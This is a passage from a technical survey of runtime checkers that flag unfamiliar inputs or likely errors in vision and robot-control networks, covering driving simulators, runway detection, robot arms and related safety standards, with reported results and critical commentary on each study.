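A more practical remedy is to wait for several strange frames in a row. If each good frame independently has a 1% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance that two more false alarms immediately follow the first is one in 10,000. Requiring three consecutive strange frames would cut 1,080 false alarms an hour to about one every nine hours. Waiting for the two extra frames takes 0.07 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.9 metres.

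Real frames are far from independent. If one false alarm instead gives the next frame a 90% chance of another, the 1,080 alarms come in about 108 bursts, averaging ten frames each. Of these bursts, 81% last at least three frames, so the same rule would leave about 87 separate false alarms an hour.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, pooled conformal p-values by multiplying them into a single number. For p-values p₁ to p_N, they computed

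M = ∫₀¹ Π ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

where the product runs over the N p-values. Each factor works like a fair bet against the image being normal. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the average of εp^(ε−1) is exactly 1 for any ε, so M has no tendency to grow. With ε = ½, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. One strange frame among nine ordinary ones leaves a stake of 0.22, while ten strange frames in a row raise it to nearly ten million. The integral averages over all values of ε, so nobody has to pick one.

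The p-values are slightly dependent because they share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues showed that this dependence can cause far too many false alarms in Fisher's test, another way to pool p-values. With three times as many test images as calibration images, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. But with 20 frames and 2,000 calibration images, the same formula gives about 5.1%, so the similarity between frames is a much bigger concern in a car.

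### Rain and painted lines in a simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their method on emergency braking in CARLA, a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to brake from initial speeds of 90 to 100 km/h. The training data covered rain settings from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100, and the network's average error was about half a metre. In one run with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped car.

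One checker used Deep SVDD, the network trained to map good images close to a fixed point, and pooled the last N frames. The other used a variational autoencoder to draw N slightly different reconstructions of each frame, pooled their p-values, and added up the results over time. Both used 8,160 images for training and 2,040 for calibration. For Deep SVDD, the table shows the stricter of the two thresholds that Cai and Koutsoukos report at each window length. The tests included 108 runs with normal rain and 92 in which the rain grew too heavy. The delay is measured from the moment the rain became too heavy.

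| Frames pooled | Normal runs with a false alarm | Heavy-rain runs missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.04 s |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s |

The longest window gave the fastest alarm, probably because the rain increased gradually. Twenty slightly odd frames can together trigger an alarm before any five of them look extreme. A long window would be slower to detect a sudden hazard, because the ordinary frames still in it would keep M low. Even in 0.66 seconds, a vehicle at 95 km/h travels more than 17 metres.

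The absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the checker rarely raises them. One published run lasts seven seconds, and if all 108 runs were that long, they would total less than 13 minutes of driving. A checker that averaged ten false alarms an hour would have a fair chance of raising none in that time. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for alarm settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so they did not set them from good data alone. They left the 1 out of the p-value formula, so an image stranger than every calibration image gets a p-value of 0 and makes M infinite.

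Deep SVDD was faster than the autoencoder, taking about 2 milliseconds per frame. The autoencoder took 37 milliseconds with ten reconstructions and 75 with twenty, and 75 is too slow for a system that receives a frame every 50 milliseconds.

In a second test, black lines painted on the road steered a simulated car off course. The checkers flagged all 105 runs with painted lines, but only 69 of those runs ended in a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to tell harmful attacks from harmless ones using images alone. In a follow-up with Li, *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020), they gave the autoencoder the network's prediction as well as the image.

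### SelfOracle: predicting a crash seconds ahead

A braking network's distance estimate is right or wrong at each frame, but a steering network's output is harder to judge because many angles are acceptable at any moment and only a series of bad ones takes the car off the road. Stocco and colleagues therefore designed their checker, SelfOracle, to predict crashes and departures from the road. It averages the reconstruction errors of the last few frames and compares this average with the threshold from the Gamma curve.

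They ran three steering networks on three simulated tracks, in normal conditions and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. They divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a success only if its window ended more than four seconds before the crash or departure. The table gives the results for a variational autoencoder, one of the two best versions.

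| False alarm rate set on the Gamma curve | Crashes and departures predicted | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports a 1% false alarm rate in normal driving alongside the 77%, but the rate in the detailed results is 4.6%. A rate of 4.6% per three-second window means about 55 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.2% means two or three.

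At the 5% setting, 28% of the alarms in changed conditions were real, far more than one in a thousand. But about one window in 17 in the simulations came before a crash or departure. A car on a public road would have many more chances to raise a false alarm for each real one.

SelfOracle still did much better than DeepRoad, an earlier input checker that predicted 33% of the crashes and departures with a false alarm rate of 9.7% in changed conditions. According to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it uses nothing from inside the steering network. SelfOracle and the steering network share only their training images.

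### SMIRK: when an alarm stops the brakes

Unlike most alarms on vehicles, an alarm in SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians, makes the vehicle less careful. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* with a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A YOLO detector then checks whether the camera shows a pedestrian there, and an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. If the autoencoder rejects the image, the car doesn't brake. Borg and colleagues wanted this because braking hard for a traffic cone can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. But if the autoencoder wrongly rejects an image of a pedestrian, the car won't brake for them.

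On test images of objects within 80 metres, the detector alone made 330 false detections, which exceeded the safety limit of one per 1,000 images. Adding the autoencoder cut false detections to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972, out of about 152,000. The system still met every requirement, because it was allowed to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

The test images contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data. The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The detector had recognised him nearly every time, but the autoencoder flagged him as unfamiliar regardless of whether the detector was correct.

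The way SMIRK combines frames makes such mistakes permanent. Once its autoencoder rejects an object, the system ignores that object in all later frames. This is appropriate for a traffic cone, but a pedestrian who is rejected once can no longer trigger the brakes.

The threshold again depended on known anomalies. Borg and colleagues chose it so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number that showed cylinders, their stand-in for unfamiliar objects. The autoencoder could not tell cylinders from people at close range, so the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. In full simulations, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, avoided a collision in 23, and never braked for the 13 moving shapes. The simulated world contained no other traffic, no bad weather and no more than one pedestrian at a time.

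### FAIL-Detect: one threshold for each moment

Robot arms that learn by imitating people can fail in many ways, and collecting examples of each is slow. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fitted their checker, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. A score that is normal while the gripper closes may be a bad sign two seconds later, so they let the threshold change during the task.

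They divide a set of successful runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μₜ at each time t, along with a width wₜ that can reflect how much the scores vary. For each run in the second group, they find the largest excess over that average:

D = max (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ

where the maximum runs over the whole task. If h is the value that 95% of these maxima stay below, the threshold at time t is μₜ + h wₜ.

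Each run contributes one number, D, so only whole runs have to be exchangeable, and the frames within a run can be correlated. The 5% false alarm rate then applies to a complete task instead of a single frame.

However, runs are much scarcer than frames. On real robots, Xu and colleagues had between 12 and 23 runs to set h from. Even if h is the highest score in 12 runs, a new successful run has a 1 in 13 (7.7%) chance of exceeding it. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 5% requires at least 19 runs.

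The most consistent of the scores tested uses a flow that learns to turn camera features and arm positions from successful runs into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared length of the noise vector the flow produces for the current moment. Like the densities discussed earlier, it would give its best value to an input mapped exactly to the centre, where almost no good examples land. It takes about 0.04 seconds to compute, while STAC, which compares 256 predicted movements at each step, takes 1.45 seconds.

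Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted. Guessing gives 50%. The simulated tasks included putting a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, sometimes with the camera shifted by 10 centimetres partway through. With the best score for each case chosen after the fact, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A team that has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat less.

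Drift caused the most trouble on the real robots. Xu and colleagues started a towel-folding task with the towel crumpled and a spatula lying next to it. They also gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to wipe up spills with white and grey ones. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most of the scores became less accurate, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to notice the change and collect those runs first. Xu and colleagues also question whether all the alarms on successful runs were false, since many of those runs were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures.

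## Whether alarms match the network's errors, 2021 to 2026

Every robot run ends in success or failure, so researchers could count the failures that FAIL-Detect caught. Most tests of checkers for vision networks instead count how many images from an unrelated collection set off an alarm. Guérin and colleagues objected that checkers are meant to stop wrong predictions, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error.

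They call the set of inputs that a network f handles correctly its scope:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

where Ω(x) is the right answer for x. An input outside this set is "out of model scope", and a perfect checker would reject exactly those inputs.

A checker that looks for unfamiliarity instead will waste good predictions on unfamiliar images and let in-distribution errors through.

Another problem is that the boundary of the training distribution is vague. Guérin and colleagues cite 2021 work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, who showed that new images are almost never weighted averages of the training images. The network therefore has to extrapolate even on ordinary test images. It is much easier to determine whether a prediction is right, because the test images have labels.

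### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested their argument on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which contains house numbers. They paired each dataset with nine sets of unfamiliar images, of which three had new classes, three had distortions such as blur, and three were made by adversarial attacks. With two networks for each dataset, this gave 54 cases. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and count how many of the network's errors it would stop.

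In at least half of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on ordinary test images. New classes should suit such a detector best, because the network cannot be right about an object it has no class for. The detector missed a larger share of the errors in the tests with distortions and attacks, and it also rejected many correct predictions.

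In the brightening example at the start of the report, the network got 6.3% of the ordinary photographs wrong and 19.6% of those brightened by one step. In a test with 10,000 of each, a detector that flagged every brightened photograph and no ordinary ones would stop 1,960 errors, miss 630 and reject 8,040 correct predictions.

Tests with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images also make detectors look more useful than they would be on a road where unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose one image in 100 shows an unfamiliar object. In 10,000 images, the same network would make 100 errors on the unfamiliar objects and about 624 on everything else. A perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would catch only 14% of all these errors.

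Guérin and colleagues then compared six real checkers, including softmax confidence, Lee and colleagues' distance and Henzinger and colleagues' boxes. The rankings for catching the network's errors differed from those for detecting unfamiliar images. The boxes caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. One weakness of the experiment is that Guérin and colleagues gave every checker the best threshold for the test, except the boxes, which need no threshold. Engineers cannot choose thresholds this way for failures they have not seen.

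### Fitting only on correct predictions

For this reason, Guérin and colleagues advise leaving misclassified training images out of the reference data. The teams of Cheng and Henzinger had already done so, and Guérin's team measured the effect by fitting one box per class, with and without those images, in all 54 cases. Leaving the images out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%. The share of alarms that were real errors stayed at about 68%, although a statistical test found a small but consistent drop.

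The gain requires only labels that engineers already have, but it is limited because a network makes few mistakes on its own training data. The ResNet in these experiments misclassified 0.25% of its CIFAR-10 training images but 6.3% of the test images. Most of the errors that matter in use resemble training images that the network classified correctly. The experiment covered only boxes, which a single outlier can stretch far, so other checkers may gain less.

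### From wrong predictions to accidents

A network's own features do not always help to detect its errors. In the paper that introduced safety gain, Guerin and colleagues fitted one-class checkers to a small CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 79%. The checkers were isolation forests, which split the data at random and flag points as anomalies if they become isolated after few splits. One checker used features from the network's third layer, and another used features from a separate autoencoder. The test included images with altered brightness.

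The reported figures imply that the checker on the network's features rejected 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct predictions, so the predictions it rejected were no more likely to be wrong than those it accepted. The autoencoder's checker did slightly better, rejecting 57% of the errors and 45% of the correct predictions. The test covered only one small network and one choice of layer, but an evaluation that counted only altered images would not have shown the problem.

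Error counts can also mislead if they ignore what the vehicle does after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars. Its checker, which was not a one-class checker, monitored image contrast and looked for objects that appeared too suddenly. It caught errors on 18.7% of frames, missed them on 6.0% and rejected correct outputs on 6.5%. But any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. Without the checker, about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident. The checker prevented about half of those accidents, but it also cut the share of time the car spent moving by 80 percentage points.

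A checker may make a drone's emergency landing safer or more dangerous. If it rejects a safe landing site and there is no other, the drone has to drop by parachute wherever it is.

### Why flag an image the network gets right

A good reply to Guérin and colleagues is that engineers can see that the network was right about a strange image only in a labelled test. In service nobody knows the right answer, so the case for trusting a prediction rests on earlier tests. If a network makes no errors on 3,000 images drawn at random from its operating domain, its error rate there is very probably below 0.1%. That result doesn't apply to snow if the domain excluded snow. The network may still be right in snow, but nobody has grounds for relying on it there.

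Safety engineers often see the checker's task as making sure that the test results still apply, rather than predicting individual errors. Hodge and colleagues write that safety guarantees cannot be assumed to hold once a system leaves its operating domain. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) sets a corresponding requirement that everything the checker accepts should lie inside the specified domain. It may then be enough to show that the network's error rate is low across the region the checker accepts.

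Knowing why an image is unfamiliar can also help engineers choose a remedy, and a count of errors would not distinguish the causes. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain, so the remedy is to restrict where the car drives. A rare European sign may be inside the domain but have too few training images, in which case the remedy is more data. If the network failed to learn a sign because of poor training settings, the remedy is retraining.

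*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) takes a position between the two sides. It calls out-of-distribution detection "often a misnomer", because it is rarely clear which distribution an image should be compared with. It proposes that familiarity should depend on the whole training set-up, including the data, the network's design and the training method, but not on one exact set of weights. If engineers train ten networks in the same way and only one handles an image correctly, Guérin and colleagues' definition puts the image inside that network's scope, while under this proposal the correct answer counts as luck.

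How much the disagreement matters depends on how often unfamiliar conditions occur and how much harm a needless alarm does. Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, three of the four researchers behind the out-of-model-scope argument, later worked with Dario and colleagues on a runway study that includes both kinds of alarm. The study uses separate checks for the operating domain, the image and the network's behaviour. It defends rejecting unfamiliar images as a precaution, but still measures every check by the errors it stops.

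### Three checks on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues define their operating domain as a cone from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway, with the aircraft up to 4 degrees to either side and rolled or turned by up to 10 degrees. Only 64% of the original training images fall within this domain. The team removed the rest and trained YOLOv5-n, a small version of the YOLO detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways. They used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Images of the same runway are so similar that splitting them at random between training and validation would make the detector look better than it is.

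The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways, one in each image. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there or placed its rectangle badly. The predicted and true rectangles had to share at least 70% of the total area they covered, a stricter limit than the usual 50%. By this standard the detector erred on 20.2% of the images. (The paper also reports that it found 78.1% of the runways, which would imply errors on at least 21.9%. The two figures may come from different confidence settings.)

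The operating-domain check compared the aircraft's position and angles with the cone, as a real aircraft could do with its other sensors. The image check measured brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The third check, a box monitor fitted only on correct detections, tested whether a detection's logits fell within the ranges seen in training.

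The first three columns of figures below are shares of all images. The last is the error rate among the images the checks accepted, calculated from the other columns.

| Checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct predictions rejected | Error rate after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
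| Boxes | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Operating domain and boxes | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the three checks caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 40.8% of the errors, which is equal to 8.2% of all images. The predictions that passed were still wrong 17.7% of the time. The boxes alone achieved almost the same improvement while rejecting about a quarter as many images.

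The operating-domain and image checks were barely better than random at finding errors. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, since the detector did almost as well outside its domain as inside it. The joint gain of 9.7% is fairly close to the sum of the separate gains, 12.7%, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the checks complement each other. But three checks that rejected errors independently at the same rates would have caught about 10.2%. The result shows that the checks overlap little, as three random filters also would.

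The image check raised more false alarms than its design would suggest. It rejected 19.1% of the test images, but it should reject at most 8% of images like those used for fitting if the team applied its example limit of 1% at each end of all four properties. Twenty-two runways were probably too few to show how much runways vary in appearance.

### The same checks in fog and noise

Dario and colleagues then damaged the test images with five kinds of corruption, each at three levels. They left the recorded positions unchanged, so the operating-domain check could not detect the damage. The table shows results for one level of each corruption, again as shares of all images.

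| Corruption and level | Network wrong | Missed by image check | Correct but rejected by image check | Missed by boxes | Correct but rejected by boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 1 | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Fog, 3 | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, 2 | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Defocus blur, 2 | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
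| Noise, 3 | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

Under the strongest noise, the box monitor missed errors on 76.9% of the images. It rejected 46% of the correct predictions but only 6% of the wrong ones. A likely reason is that the monitor examines the logits of each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine and cannot raise an alarm when noise keeps the detector from finding any runway.

The image check caught every error in the same test, but only because it rejected every image. It also rejected every image under the two stronger levels of defocus blur and of noise, and under the strongest level of brightness. Such rejection is sensible when four predictions in five are wrong, but it is harder to defend in heavy fog, where the check rejected 95% of the images although the detector was still right on about 71% of them. Dario and colleagues accept such losses because corrupted images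 are rare in operation. But fog is common at some airports, and a landing aid is most valuable when the pilot can see little.

Frosted blur is also a problem for the precautionary argument. At level 2 it nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the image check rejected 19.4% of the images, about as many as when they were clean, because the blur hardly affected the four properties the check uses. A simple familiarity check can therefore miss changes that increase errors, in addition to flagging harmless ones.

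Dario and colleagues recommend using the image check first and the box monitor for finer decisions. They also conclude that the checks reject too many good predictions for a safety-critical system.

### Training on labelled misses

To catch errors, engineers can run the network on labelled images, record where it fails and train a checker on the results. This may find more of them than one-class methods do, but it gives up the main advantage of those methods, which is that they need no examples of failure.

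Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested this on people in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They labelled an image unsafe if a YOLOv8 detector missed anyone in it. Their checker, KGFP, turns features from the detector and from DINO, a large pretrained vision network, into two vectors of 64 numbers each. The anomaly score is the angle between the vectors, which training makes small for safe images and large for unsafe ones.

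For comparison, they fitted three one-class checkers to the detector's features on safe images only. GRAM stores the range of values taken by products of feature maps. ViM measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation, and the third checker uses the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. The table gives the AUROC for separating unsafe images from safe ones. The last column shows the average over six sets of unusual images, including sketches, tattoos and bad weather.

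| Checker | Fitted on | COCO | Unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGFP | Safe and unsafe images | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Nearest neighbours | Safe images | 0.543 | 0.689 |
| ViM | Safe images | 0.533 | 0.662 |
| GRAM | Safe images | 0.525 | 0.524 |

On ordinary photographs, the one-class checkers performed close to chance. The images in which the detector missed someone did not look unusual by any of the three scores. Two of the checkers did better on the unusual images, where strangeness and detector errors coincide more often.

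The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in the ordinary photographs. It found 84.5% in the images that KGFP accepted, with a threshold set to reject 5% of safe images. The one-class checkers raised the figure to 65.5% at most. On the unusual images, with the same threshold, KGFP raised it from 29.1% to 34.2%, and nearest neighbours raised it to 32.8%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both familiar and unusual images, which contradicts its results. KGFP did worse than ViM on sketches and worse than nearest neighbours on handmade objects.

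Labels account for only part of KGFP's lead. A checker trained on the same labels but using only DINO's features reached 69.1% on the ordinary photographs, while a simpler design using both DINO's and the detector's features reached 83.7%. So the labels were most useful when the checker also had the detector's features. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because a checker could do fairly well just by recognising crowds. The more people an image contains, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one.

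### A smaller gain on the road

Labels helped much less in *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026). *TRIM* monitored a detector that uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, instead of a camera. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed a road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Errors made up 3,040 of the 22,507 training frames and 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

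TRIM reduces each feature map to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then processes these numbers from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds. The best version had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.617 for a nearest-neighbour checker fitted only on error-free frames.

Several differences contribute to this gap. Training on labelled errors raised the AUROC from 0.617 to 0.679 with the same 3,200 numbers from a single frame. Using four frames raised it to 0.692, and leaving out the detector's last monitored layer raised it to 0.704. Detector confidence scored 0.436, worse than chance, probably because frames with errors tend to contain more objects and so are more likely to include a confident detection.

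The best version of TRIM had to reject 75.9% of the good frames to catch 95% of the errors, and the nearest-neighbour checker had to reject 87.4%. About 18% of TRIM's alarms would then be real, compared with 15% if frames were picked at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend TRIM as one signal among several, not as an alarm on its own.

### Failed runs as training data for robots

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on robot arms. The system has a detector that assesses the current camera image and a predictor that estimates how risky the scene will be after the robot's next planned movements. Both learn from successful and failed runs. The target risk is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one, so nobody has to mark when a failure began. An alarm sounds if either part's output exceeds its threshold, which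 Liu and colleagues set from successful runs alone.

Two of the rival checkers, RND and LogpZO, were trained only on successes. SAFE, like ReAP, also learns from failures. RND trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copy is accurate only for inputs like the training data, so RND uses the copying error as its anomaly score. LogpZO is the flow-based score from FAIL-Detect.

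The table gives balanced accuracy, the measure used for FAIL-Detect. Each column is a different robot-control network on simulated tasks.

| Checker | Trained on | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | Successes | 0.715 | 0.874 | 0.733 | 0.585 |
| LogpZO | Successes | 0.531 | 0.862 | 0.775 | 0.561 |
| SAFE, simpler version | Both | 0.687 | 0.869 | 0.668 | 0.559 |
| ReAP | Both | 0.770 | 0.865 | 0.785 | 0.779 |

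RND had a higher balanced accuracy than this version of SAFE in all four columns, although it was trained without failures. The comparison is a little unfair to SAFE because Liu and colleagues replaced its original labels with their rising ones. When every moment of a failed run was labeled a failure, SAFE's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA was 0.797 instead of 0.687, but its alarms came much later.

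ReAP was clearly best only for Fast-WAM. For OpenVLA and π0.5, FIPER did better, with 0.808 and 0.815. FIPER is a checker that combines the novelty of what the robot sees with the uncertainty of its planned movements. ReAP's advantage is in timing. It led in all four cases on Liu and colleagues' main measure, which gives less credit for later alarms, so an alarm halfway through a failed run earns half the credit.

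On real robots, ReAP had higher balanced accuracy than LogpZO for folding cloth (0.713 versus 0.650), stacking plates (0.900 versus 0.893) and picking up cubes (0.800 versus 0.632). The near-tie on plates means little, because that test had only about ten failed runs.

Training on labelled failures helped much less on new tasks. When Liu and colleagues held three simulated tasks out of training, ReAP's balanced accuracy for OpenVLA fell to 0.677, while RND scored 0.661. Both scores varied between training runs by more than the difference between them. KGFP's lead also shrank when the images changed. A checker trained on failures learns mainly about the kinds of failure in its training set, so a team that expects new conditions has less to gain from collecting labelled failures.

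### What guidance and standards ask

Aviation guidance addresses familiarity more directly than errors. Valentin and colleagues consider the "situation representation", the network's internal description of the scene, the least developed of EASA's three monitoring targets. They propose rejecting an image if it lacks the internal features that the network's final step has been shown to rely on. They call such an image "out-of-model-scope". Guérin and colleagues use the same term, but the meanings differ because an image can have all the right features and still produce a wrong answer.

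It is also unclear how to turn an operating domain into a check. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the network. In the runway study, for example, the domain required clear weather, but the images had no weather records, so the check covered only the aircraft's position and angles.

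EASA has since moved towards formal rules. In November 2025, it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It wrote the specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act and hopes to extend them to more areas of aviation.

For cars, ISO 21448 became a full standard in 2022. It classifies driving scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless. Manufacturers who follow it must reduce the hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Alarms about unfamiliar inputs can help uncover the unknown ones, but they cover only part of the problem, because a missed pedestrian in plain daylight may belong to a scenario that engineers already know. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI components and calls for a reasoned safety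 argument that covers the data, the testing and the measures taken while the vehicle is in use.

Neither document prescribes a type of checker or a detection rate, so manufacturers have to set their own requirements based on the risk they can accept. If at most 1% of the runway detector's accepted predictions may be wrong, its checks would have to catch 96% of the errors, even with no false alarms. The box monitor caught 20% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 48%.

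## Borrowing features from large pretrained networks, 2021 to 2026

The checks on the runway detector used a few logits and simple image statistics. Engineers can give a checker much richer information by taking feature vectors from a second network that others have already trained on a large, varied set of images. PANDA, an early method of this kind published in 2021, started with a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and adapted its features to the good images.

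Later checkers mostly leave the borrowed network unchanged. CLIP, a popular choice, was trained on 400 million captioned images. Its training moves each image's feature vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. DINO was trained on unlabelled photographs to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph, and DINOv2 extends the method to a larger collection. Grounding DINO is a different kind of network, an object detector that searches for whatever a text describes.

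### What the checker gains and loses

A car maker may buy its vision network from a supplier that keeps the hidden layers secret. A checker with borrowed features can still be used, because it needs only the camera image. Retraining the monitored network doesn't change the checker's scores, but engineers still have to test how well its alarms match the new network's errors.

This loss is barely noticeable in checkers fitted only on good data. Zimmermann and colleagues fitted ViM, one of their one-class checkers, separately to features from DINO and from the YOLO detector it was guarding. On ordinary photographs, the detector found 65.2% of the people in the images that the DINO version accepted. The result with the YOLO version was almost the same, and both were barely better than using no checker.

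*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also questions the value of internal access. It covers two driving networks, one that maps lanes and one that plans the car's path. In checkers that already used the network's output and other information available while driving, adding hidden-layer features brought no statistically clear gain. This result may not apply to checkers with borrowed features, which usually use neither the network's hidden layers nor its output.

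### A benchmark on German streets

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed driving test of this design. It compared 19 versions of CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO. The test used the training set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities, as reference data and took its good test images from the Cityscapes validation set.

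The anomalies were new objects, new viewing conditions or both. The tests for new objects used Lost and Found, a collection of images of real obstacles on German roads, and Cityscapes images with objects painted in by a generative model. The tests for new conditions used Cityscapes images with artificial fog, rain or lens flare, and ACDC, which pairs real images of fog, night, rain and snow with clear-weather images of the same places. In the ACDC tests, the clear-weather images served as reference data. Scenes from India and another set of obstacle images combined new objects with new conditions.

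Keser and colleagues modelled the features in five ways. The first averages the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, over all n reference images:

c(f) = (1/n) Σ cos(f, fᵢ)

The second method computes a single cosine, between f and the average reference vector. Keser and colleagues consider the first method too slow for live use because it compares each new image with every reference image. But if u and uᵢ are f and the reference vectors scaled to length 1, the first method's sum equals u · (1/n) Σ uᵢ. Engineers can compute the average (1/n) Σ uᵢ in advance, so both methods need only one comparison per image. Both also have the weakness of a single centre described earlier.

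The third method is a one-class support vector machine, and the fourth is a mixture of Gaussians. Keser and colleagues chose the number of Gaussians by minimising the Akaike information criterion, 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data. A single Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions has about 526,000 parameters, so adding another lowers the criterion only if it improves the fit a great deal.

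### How a normalizing flow works

The fifth method is a normalizing flow, the kind of model that gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs it was trained on. Here it transforms feature vectors instead of images. Each step must be reversible and must stretch the space by an amount the computer can calculate.

Keser and colleagues used a design called Real-NVP, which meets both conditions by splitting the vector into two halves, x₁ and x₂:

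y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are small neural networks, and the multiplication is done number by number. The first half passes through unchanged, so anyone who has y₁ can compute s and t again and recover x₂ as (y₂ − t(y₁)) · exp(−s(y₁)). The networks themselves never have to be inverted. The logarithm of the stretching is simply the sum of the outputs of s, so for one step

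log p(x) = log p_z(y) + Σ s(x₁)

where p_z is the standard Gaussian density. The next step rearranges the numbers so that other features change too. Keser and colleagues tried two, four and six steps.

The two features in the earlier example each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For a given x₁, the second feature has mean 0.9x₁ and variance 0.19. One step with exp(s) = 2.29 and t = −2.06x₁ subtracts that mean and rescales the remainder. It maps (2, 2) to (2, 0.46) and (2, −2) to (2, −8.7). The squared lengths of the outputs, 4.2 and 80, equal the squared Mahalanobis distances of the original points.

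A flow can also model data that lie along a curve. Suppose the first feature is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is the square of the first plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The point (0, 1) lies far from this curve, but it is the mean of the data, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0. A flow step with exp(s) = 10 and t = −10x₁² maps this point to (0, 10), where its squared distance from the origin is 100.

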